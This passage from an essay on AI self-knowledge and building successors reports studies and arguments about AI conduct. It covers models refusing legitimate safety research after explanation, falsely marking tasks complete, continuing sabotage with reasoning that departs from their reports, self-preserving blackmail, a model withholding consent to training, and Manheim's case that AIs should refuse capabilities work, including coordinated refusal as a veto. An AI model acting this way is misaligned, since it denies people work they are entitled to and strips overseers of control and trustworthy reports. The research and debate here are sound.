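They may also lack the kind of goals that Salib's argument requires. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, told five open-weight models that they had built a much more capable successor on an operator's instructions and would retire once it was in use. Each model then chose whether the successor would be a continuation of itself, be independent but more obedient to the old model than to the operator, or follow the operator. The models chose to have it follow the operator 96%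 of the time and never chose to put themselves in charge. In another scenario, they agreed 58% of the time to let an unrelated AI replace them if it could do the job equally well.

The models were willing to leave the operator in charge, but they did seem to favour a successor that shared their preferences. In a further scenario, no backup of the old model would remain, and the model could give its successor either its own preferences or different ones. The models chose their own about 98% of the time.

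Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what the model means by "I". The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgments. Some versions learned that "I" is their model family, their goal or their preferences, all of which a successor could share. These versions made the successor their own continuation 43–48% of the time. Versions that identified with their exact parameters or with one running process still chose the operator about 85% of the time.

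A little training about identity therefore moved the models closer to the agents Salib describes, but they tried to continue themselves instead of holding back. The set-up encouraged this because it let a model choose what its successor would be like, which removed the alignment problem that Salib expects to deter it. The set-up also didn't let the models decline to build a successor. The models were answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and they might behave differently in a real training run.

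### Models that declined

Some models have declined to help with research on other AIs. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models a simulated job as a research assistant inside Anthropic and asked them to help change or monitor an AI's behaviour, for example by producing training data that would make it less inclined to preserve itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused. The older Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 hardly ever did.

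Some of the refusals sound like deference. The two models sometimes objected to tasks that would contribute to their own training, saying that an AI shouldn't do such work and that people should approve and oversee it. When a task would affect models already in use, they sometimes called it too far-reaching and offered recommendations instead. But they also refused on the grounds that an AI's wish to preserve itself could be valid, or that AIs should be free to report wrongdoing. In those cases, the model was defending its own view of what AIs should be like against the people trying to change them.

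A lack of skill isn't among the main reasons that Souly and colleagues list. The models questioned whether an AI should do the work, or whether anyone should, but apparently not whether they would do it well. Nor does Salib's explanation fit, since the models refused about as often when the work was on a different AI as when it was on themselves. (They might still have expected the other AI to replace them.)

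The refusals weren't very firm. The early Opus 4.5 refused slightly less often when it could reason first, sometimes because it decided that it was overthinking. When the models worked without a user, they often marked a task as complete without attempting it, which would mislead anyone who saw only that signal. After two or three automatic reminders, they sometimes did the work.

The models also refused to help with some of the researchers' real work. Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't format text describing the test scenarios, because it didn't want to assist research involving deception. It also objected to editing transcripts so that models under test would report being in real use, and agreed only after the researcher wrote a page of answers explaining why the work mattered. The early Opus 4.5 refused even then. An AI that is wrong about which research is dangerous can obstruct the people trying to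 make AIs safer.

Newer models rarely slow down or decline to build a successor. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues) found almost no refusals from Claude Mythos Preview or an early version of Claude Opus 4.7. UK AISI, the British government institute that ran both studies, describes this as an improvement on earlier models. It probably is, given what the earlier models refused to do. But some of those refusals came with a request for human oversight, and a developer who trains a model to stop refusing could easily remove that request too. It would be worth testing separately whether newer models both do the work and ask people to check it.

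Models sometimes object to how developers train them but don't decline any work. In interviews with Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 consistently said it wouldn't consent to training that shapes what it reports about itself. Anthropic also found that the model often prioritizes being consulted about versions of itself without safeguards. The model expressed concern that it may describe its situation positively only because of its training. This raises doubt about how far people can trust its self-reports, including any assessment of its own skill.

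Users can also mistake a developer's restriction for a model's reluctance. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited how well the model helped with building frontier language models, including the systems for training them. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that this avoids speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* contrasts this undisclosed weakening with cybersecurity and biology requests, where Anthropic told users that a weaker model was answering. Fortune (2026) reported an immediate backlash because users could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Anthropic chose the restriction, so it isn't evidence of whether Fable 5 itself was reluctant to help.

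### Should AIs refuse?

Salib predicts that AIs won't want to build stronger systems. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, an essay written largely for near-future AIs, Manheim argues that AIs should refuse to help build them. Manheim thinks an AI has little to gain from this work, because its developer will try to give the next model whatever goals suit the company, will probably fail, and will discard the old model either way. Manheim adds that even an AI that cared nothing for people should worry, because people could lose control of the future without any AI gaining it, and a ruthless competition for resources would be bad for AIs too.

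Manheim thinks that until alignment is much more robust, AIs should refuse all research on future systems that isn't primarily about safety. A well-motivated AI has a reason to do so. Manheim points out that nobody has shown that human oversight of such research works, so the AI can't rely on people to catch its mistakes.

This rule would suit an AI that is bad at judging its own skill, since it only has to classify the work, not estimate how likely it is to succeed. But classifying the work can be hard, because a company that asks an AI to align its successor is usually also making the successor more capable, and a better training method may improve both alignment and capability.

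One objection that readers raised to *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* was that an AI may decide that refusing is pointless because another company's AI will go ahead. Suppose an AI thinks its successor has a 70% chance of being good. In the earlier example, building it alone is worth −23 and declining is worth 0. Now suppose that whoever builds first prevents the other from building, and that if the AI declines, there is a 90% chance that a rival will build a successor with only a 60% chance of being good. Declining is then worth −30.6, so the AI should build. It should decline only if the chance that the rival goes ahead is below about 68%.

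The reasoning is valid, but it depends on the AI correctly judging that it is better at alignment than its rival. Two AIs could each give themselves a 70% chance of aligning a successor and the other a 60% chance, and both would race to build one that they expected to do more harm than good. Building first may also fail to stop the rival, in which case the AI has only added a second danger.

The same reader thought that training might favour AIs that hold convenient beliefs, such as that their current methods will probably work on the next system. Developers could cause this unintentionally by rewarding AIs for finishing their research. Such beliefs would weaken the AI's pause where it is most vulnerable, in the AI's judgment of whether alignment is solved.

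Another reader replied that AIs should become less uncertain about the danger as they learn to think more clearly. That may be true of the danger in general, but clear thinking can't fully replace feedback, and even a very capable AI may get little feedback on its own alignment skill.

Another objection is that an AI may be able to improve itself without creating a successor unlike itself. The methods that produced it evidently work for an AI of its kind, so it could make careful changes that preserve its character. It would progress a little more slowly than a reckless competitor, but it wouldn't need to stop. If that is right, AIs are in a better position than people, and Salib's comparison fails. The AI would still have to judge whether each change had preserved its character, and gradual changes to it might be hard to notice.

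Even a justified refusal may achieve little. One reader found it hard to imagine an AI company stopping because its automated researcher told it to. People might not be able to follow the AI's reasons, they would badly want to continue, and managers might press them to train the AI to stop objecting. Manheim concedes that companies can keep trying until an AI complies, but thinks a refusal may be hard to train away, because a model that can tell training from real use may learn to comply only in training. That would not reassure people who want an honest AI, since they would discover the refusal only when they most needed the work.

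### A pause led by AIs

Wei Dai worries about AIs that surpass people in most fields but remain bad at philosophy, including questions about what is valuable. By the time such AIs exist, it may be too late for people to stop the transition. Dai sees one narrow way out, in which the AIs themselves bring about a pause because they realize that they are bad at philosophy *and* understand what this means strategically. Dai expects AIs to lack this strategic understanding by default, even when they can already create the next generation, but thinks this may be somewhat easier to fix than bad philosophy.

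An AI could easily doubt its own philosophical reasoning without seeing a reason to stop building its successor. If asked whether philosophers have settled what makes a life go well, it will probably say no, and it may add that it isn't sure of its own reasoning on the subject. It could then go back to training a successor that will advise millions of people on how to live. To see a reason to stop, it must also recognize that the successor will be more capable without necessarily being wiser, that people may come to rely on the successor's mistakes, and that waiting would keep better options open.

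Dai asks more of AIs than Salib does. For a pause, Salib requires an AI to know that a stronger system could have the wrong goals. Dai also requires it to know that it may be unable to work out what the right goals are, and to act on this. In the research studies, agents sometimes recorded serious doubts about their work and then carried on as before, which fits Dai's pessimism. But the strategic lesson, that an agent that is bad at philosophy should be slow to make irreversible decisions, is short and general. An AI could learn it from someone else and accept it without becoming good at philosophy.

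### Declining and obeying

If people tell an AI to build a successor and it refuses, it may no longer be deferring to them. A useful test is whether they can still build the successor, knowing what the AI has done and why. An AI that refuses openly and gives its reasons passes this test.

An AI that secretly obstructs work on its successor takes the decision about whether to build it away from people. Salib suggests that AIs might do this to stop people from building something dangerous. They could corrupt research data, add bugs to code, damage hardware, or produce false results that lead to dead ends. One reader of Manheim's essay imagines an AI secretly causing a catastrophe to frighten people into slowing down.

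An AI that knows it is bad at alignment has an especially weak case for secretly sabotaging research. It would have to judge which research is dangerous, and it may be no better at that than at aligning a successor. The sabotage would also make the people it works with less competent, because they would learn from false results. And they might never find the AI's mistakes, because it would be hiding the evidence.

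When an AI secretly obstructs work, outsiders can't tell whether it means well. Another reader described an exercise in which people played governments and AIs. The player in charge of a Western AI had good intentions and kept sandbagging to ensure a smooth transition. The other players on that side were horrified because they assumed the AI was misaligned and had no way of knowing otherwise.

Kirk and colleagues found no model that began to sabotage safety research on its own. They also gave models a work history in which an AI had already begun sabotaging the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and the early Opus 4.7 in none. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning didn't match what it told users in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for the two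 4.6 models. All the models could tell these tests from real use when asked, so they may behave differently in a real company.

Open refusal is harder to reconcile with deference when people can't easily replace the AI. A developer loses little if one of many systems declines and another can do the job, but if every copy of the model that does most of the company's research declines at once, the refusal works as a veto. Both Salib and Manheim hope that AIs could coordinate like this, which would make a pause more effective but give people less control over it. In another exercise, an American AI openly refused to work on capabilities until people it trusted ran the AI companies, using its refusal to bargain for a change in who held power.

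An AI can avoid much of this difficulty by deferring to the people in charge instead of acting on its own judgement. It could tell them that it doesn't trust its methods, ask them to read its reasons before confirming the instruction, and offer to help with tests in the meantime. If they confirm, it faces a real conflict. An AI that followed Potham and Harms's proposal would go ahead, because it aims to keep its principal in control. An AI that cared most about the outcome might still refuse, and it could be right to if the people in charge had ignored a serious danger.

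An AI could refuse to build its successor and still remain under human control if it didn't hinder anyone else, hide anything or resist retraining. But it would no longer be deferring to people on whether it should do the work itself. In Christiano's terms, an AI that is trying to do what people want has a good reason to question an instruction based on a mistake. Once people understand its doubts and still want the successor, it no longer has that reason and can only appeal to its own view of what is right.

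## Can training, testing or fixed rules make up for poor self-knowledge?

An AI that asks for help or declines to build is acting on its opinion of its own skill, and that opinion is often too high. Developers can train the AI to judge its skill more accurately, have other people test it so that its own opinion matters less, or require it to defer however skilled it thinks it is. None of these remedies provides a competent person to defer to, though all of them work better if there is one.

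### Rewarding accurate confidence

Companies often train models on questions with known answers, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model loses nothing by guessing under this scheme, so it learns to guess confidently. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model states an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and earns

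reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts.

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. If it states 90%, it loses 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, or 0.57 on average. If it states 30%, it loses 0.49 when it is right and 0.09 when it is wrong, or 0.21 on average. No other number does better. When the true chance is *p* and the model states *q*, the average loss is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The model can control only the second term, which is zero when its stated confidence is accurate.

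A model could also avoid any Brier loss by answering wrongly on purpose and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't increase the model's total reward under their scheme. A calibrated model with probability *p* of answering correctly receives an average reward of *p*², so an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success averages 0.09, while a deliberate mistake gets zero. This result depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts, a deliberate mistake would get a higher average reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success was below about 65%.

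They trained a small Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that it often couldn't know the answer. With the usual reward, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points. With the new reward it was 3 points, and the model answered almost as many questions correctly. Telling the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the gap only to 34 points.

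On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points with the new reward, 46 with the usual one and 40 for the original model. The AUROC was 0.68 with the new reward and 0.50 with the usual one, so some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones carried over too. But Damani and colleagues say that the error on unfamiliar questions is often still high, and that the model may be confident in two contradictory answers.

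A 21-point error would still matter a great deal when an AI decides whether to build a successor. In the earlier example, the AI built alone when it put the chance of a good successor at 97%. If the true chance were 70% and the AI put it at 91%, it would ask for a review instead. That would reduce the expected loss from 23 to 7.7, but the AI still should have declined to build.

### Questions that nobody can mark

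Developers can't calculate the Brier score without *c*, which nobody knows on a hard-to-supervise task. They could use a reviewer's verdict instead, but then the AI would learn to predict the reviewer. Suppose 30% of an AI's results are sound, but reviewers approve 80% of them. Always stating 80% would give the AI an average loss of 0.16, compared with 0.41 for always stating the true figure of 30%. Training would therefore push the AI to state 80% even if it knew the true figure.

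The alternative is to train on tasks with known answers and hope that good judgement carries over to alignment. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a similar problem with good behaviour. In tests with fictional dilemmas, some older Claude models had misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but this only reduced its rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also gave good ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

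Another set of training data, made up of conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on it also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on close copies of the test raised the test score but did not improve audit results as much. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

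Developers could try something similar for self-knowledge. They could train an AI to advise a researcher who trusts a safety test too much, or train it on stories about an AI that discovers that all its tests share a false assumption. An AI trained only to sound modest about a few well-known benchmarks might not be modest about anything else, and its developers would have lost one way to notice this.

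Kutasov and colleagues used training to change what models tended to do when the right choice was fairly clear. This kind of training could make an AI care more about its successor's safety or act more readily on its doubts. But an AI can understand exactly why it should doubt its work and still not know whether the chance of a fault is 2% or 30%, and the decision depends on that number.

The gains might also be narrow. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey wrote this in December, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues reported their experiments, which mostly used older models. Those experiments show that some training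 carries over surprisingly well, but developers shouldn't assume that any particular lesson will.

### Drawing out what a model already knows

A model may contain better information about its work than its reports include. Researchers have tried to extract this information with methods that don't require people to know the answers to hard questions. Some train on easy questions with known answers and apply the result to hard ones. Others use no known answers and look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates statements from their opposites.

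*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods under three conditions likely in real use and found none that was reliable under all three. In one condition, the prompt contained a distraction more noticeable to the model than the truth. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. An AI assessing a successor will face many similar distractions if its developers are hoping for good news.

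In another condition, the methods had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones when the available training examples were all or nearly all safe. Only one method achieved an AUROC above 0.75. It used simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger instead of those examples. Its AUROC was 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion.

The third condition is the closest to conceptual alignment research. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, but every method they tested was either about equally confident about both or failed in some other way. One method marked every politically liberal answer as correct, according to the researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety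 of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

Combining several methods helped in some cases but not reliably. The researchers acknowledge that mixing mathematics with politics is unrealistic, and they used Llama models that are now old. But their warning about silent failure doesn't depend on the model. People need these methods most where they have no answers to check against, so a method could fail there unnoticed for a long time.

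### The Basin of Good Deference

If developers can't trust an AI's estimate of its skill, they can measure the skill themselves. Ryan Greenblatt explains what they would need to measure in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which considers when people could hand over nearly all work on future AI systems to AIs. (Greenblatt calls this deferring to AIs, so the word has the opposite direction there.)

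Greenblatt's "Basin of Good Deference" extends Christiano's basin of attraction to cover skill as well as motive. An AI in this basin is aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are better in all three respects, and to avoid causing a catastrophe along the way. Wisdom here mostly means good judgement where there is little or no feedback. In terms of the toy model, such an AI removes more misalignment than it adds.

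Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but less sure that it is easy to reach. A reasonable target, Greenblatt thinks, is an AI that matches top human experts at safety research and strategic judgement. Greenblatt would hand over to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability required, because less capable AIs are easier to check and less likely to scheme. With a good start, such AIs might have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month of lead time.

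The first AIs needn't be good at everything, because people can fill in for them. If an AI could safely do all the research but had poor strategic judgment, people could keep making the strategic choices until a later AI was ready. This division of labour is sensible, but somebody has to know what the AI is bad at.

Greenblatt points out that alignment and judgement are hard to evaluate, so AIs won't necessarily know how much effort to put into improving their own or their successors'. An AI that thinks it removes half of the misalignment in each generation, when it removes only a tenth, will move on to the next generation far too early. Greenblatt also wants the AIs to keep reassessing the handover and bring people back in if it is going badly, but this safeguard works only if the AIs can tell when it is.

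### Testing an AI before relying on it

Greenblatt therefore proposes a range of tests. Developers could remove key discoveries in a field that people already understand, such as string theory, from an AI's training data and see how much progress it makes in that field. They could also ask an AI to reproduce or improve on unpublished research, such as work held by MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk that may resemble the hardest alignment research. Kirgis and colleagues' study of two unpublished papers was a small test of this kind.

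Developers could also give the AI real alignment tasks and gradually increase their scope, or give it narrower exams. Exams take the least effort, but they may also be the weakest evidence that an AI is good at alignment. *Alignment is not solved* reports that Claude models had been passing a test from Anthropic's alignment team since Claude Sonnet 3.7, which nobody would now trust to align a successor.

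The most useful test here measures how well an AI's good performance carries over to tasks people can't check. Developers would deliberately train an AI with weak oversight on short tasks, then use better oversight to grade it on longer and harder ones. They could repeat this with different amounts of oversight to estimate how much performance falls as tasks move further from the training, then extend the trend to tasks that nobody can grade. Greenblatt doubts that the trend will be regular. Developers could test calibration the same way. Damani and colleagues found that the calibration gap grew from 3 points on familiar questions to 21 on unfamiliar ones, which would be one step along such a curve.

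If developers also asked the AI to predict its grades, even a short series of tests could reveal a large error in its predictions. An AI with a 97% success rate would pass ten independent tests in a row 74% of the time. The AI in the successor example, which believes its rate is 97% when it is really 70%, would pass all ten only about 3% of the time. If the graders missed 40% of its failures, that chance would rise to 14%. If they missed all of its failures, it would pass every test, which would seem to confirm its mistaken opinion.

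Greenblatt expects behavioural tests to help improve AIs but not to provide a high level of assurance. Even that assumes developers have ruled out scheming in some other way, because a schemer could behave well during tests and badly otherwise. Checking a project that would take people several years may take them months or years. Some tasks, including training a more powerful AI, are too dangerous to use as tests until the AI has passed others. So, at least the first time, people would have to judge an AI's skill at building successors from its skill at other tasks.

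### Judging the work and judging where it came from

People who can't check a piece of work directly can still learn something about it from how it was produced. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, and calls checking the work itself output-focused evaluation. In Carlsmith's example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can examine the book, or find out about the professors who wrote it and how they worked. Most evaluation mixes the two, and the process matters more as the output gets harder to judge.

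Chen and colleagues' benchmarks mainly score the model that an agent's method produces. In its account of the study, Anthropic says that even its behavioural audits are only proxies for misalignment in real use, and that the researchers didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Carlsmith points out that people often have good evidence about the process behind human research. They know that a colleague is mostly trying to do good work, rather than to flatter them or exploit a weakness in how they judge it. Such evidence is harder to get for AIs, so direct checks of the work have to be better. This is one reason people who can evaluate each other's alignment research well enough may not be able to evaluate an AI's.

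A well-motivated AI removes only part of this difficulty. If people somehow knew that it was trying its best, they could stop looking for flattery and tricks, but they would still have to look for honest mistakes. Greenblatt's tests are one way to get evidence that the process is *competent*. An AI that has repeatedly done good work in fields where people can check it deserves more trust in a field where they can't, though how much more depends on how similar the fields are.

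People can also study the process by reading an AI's written reasoning, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If an AI considers and dismisses a doubt about its successor without writing it down, a reader will see no sign of it. Lindsey's team is working on tools that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

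Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about a gradual approach. People can check some alignment research with experiments or formal proofs, so they could automate that first and have the AIs work on better ways to evaluate the rest. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve evaluation problems, since the same problems hold back the automation of other valuable work. Greenblatt agrees that companies will fix many of the faults that quickly make AIs less useful, but expects more trouble with faults that matter mainly on long, confusing tasks.

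### Rules that don't depend on the AI's opinion

Several developers have published principles that require their models to accept human control. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, explains why Claude should act in certain ways and sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic asks for this because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Claude may still object openly and refuse work it finds unethical, but it shouldn't resist correction through lies or sabotage.

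OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, in October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Models should also be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about.

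Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which THE Journal covered in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training.

Anthropic's reason for prioritizing oversight applies directly to an AI that is bad at alignment and doesn't know it. Such an AI will think each order to stop is a mistake, and it should stop anyway. OpenAI's requirement that an AI be truthful about its uncertainty helps less, because an overconfident AI can sincerely report that it has no doubts. Microsoft's rule about failing a task gives an AI a clear alternative to finishing by any means, which many agents in earlier studies seemed to lack.

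But a rule about accepting a stop order only helps if somebody gives the order, and the people in charge may see no reason to, particularly if they have just read a confident report. To cover this case, a rule would have to require review at a specific event, such as the release of a successor, even if nobody, including the AI, is worried.

In the earlier successor example, if an AI puts the chance of a good successor at 97%, a compulsory review loses 1.2 if the AI is right and gains 15.3 if the true chance is 70%. The rule is worthwhile if the true chance is really 70% for more than about 1 in 14 of the AIs that report 97%. Models have been overconfident on difficult software tasks, so a developer without a good record of an AI's alignment work should probably assume that the share is higher than that.

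The loss is small here because the example counts only one decision and a fairly quick review. An AI that really is better at alignment than its reviewers would lose more, especially if they kept blocking good work. The rule would apply to every later successor, long after the AI had earned some trust. A developer could relax the rule as the record of outside tests grew, which is a better reason for doing so than the AI's growing confidence.

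Writing a rule down doesn't make a model follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Deciding whether to interrupt a promising training run because of one odd result is one such case.

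A developer can enforce the most important rules outside the model, so that they don't depend on its obedience. If an AI can't release a successor without a named person's permission, its opinion of its own skill can't lead directly to a release. This resembles Carey's proposal to make shutdown depend on a small, verified part of the system. External enforcement is less useful for the many small judgements in a research project.

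### The limits of reviewers

Compulsory review helps less if the reviewers catch fewer bad successors. The reviewers in the calculation stopped 60% of them. If they stopped only 20%, review would lower the payoff from 6.7 to 4.3 when the AI was right to report 97%, and raise it only from −23 to −19.7 when the AI was really at 70%. The rule would then be worthwhile only if more than about two in five of the AIs reporting 97% were really at 70%. For the AIs at 70%, a rule against building at all would do far better, with a payoff of 0.

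The disagreement among alignment researchers suggests that many of them are often wrong, but Greenblatt thinks AIs with similar judgement would probably suffice. He names four well-known people in AI safety who disagree strongly about the field (Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares), and would accept AIs with judgement as good as any of theirs. Poorer judgement within this range might make the work several times slower, but experiments could settle many of the disagreements. Bowkis and colleagues' argument gives more reason to worry about errors that experiments don't expose, since people may act on those before anybody corrects them. A mediocre reviewer is more likely to let through a disaster, rather than mainly waste time, if experiments miss many of the important errors.

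Human review may also be too slow. Greenblatt imagines AIs that work about 50 times as fast as people, so during a one-week review they could have done what would take a person nearly a year. A company that expects a competitor to skip the review will be tempted to skip it too. Greenblatt thinks that once AIs are safely in the basin, people should hand over fully, because human work would be too slow to compete. Carlsmith suggests that people could check research while the AIs carry on, and step in only if they find a problem. This would avoid much of the delay for experiments that people can repeat or discard, but it wouldn't work for releasing a successor, which people have to check before the release.

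AI reviewers could keep up, but they may have the same blind spots as the AI they review. Kutasov and colleagues found that selecting training examples with a preference model, which scores responses during training, worked even worse than having a language model check that the AI had resisted the temptation. They think the preference model, like Claude itself at the time, had a poor sense of what good behaviour looked like in those situations. Reviewers from other companies may not solve this, since models from three companies have shown the same false optimism about software.

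In the same study, Claude produced the conversations about ethical dilemmas by writing a response, reviewing it alongside the relevant part of the constitution, and then rewriting it. Models trained on the final responses misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. So a model whose judgement was unreliable on its own could improve its work considerably when it had a good written standard to compare it with. An AI reviewer could probably check in the same way whether a team had followed an agreed testing procedure. It would have much more trouble judging whether the procedure could detect the faults that matter, because nobody has a written standard for that.

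Developers can measure how good their reviewers are. They could plant hidden faults in some small models, mix these with sound ones, and have people and AIs review them all without knowing which are which. If the reviewers found 12 of 20 faults and wrongly rejected few sound models, a company would have some basis for relying on them, but if they found only 4, it would have good reason to wait rather than seek their approval. The test would probably overstate the reviewers' ability, though, because people can only plant faults that somebody has thought of.
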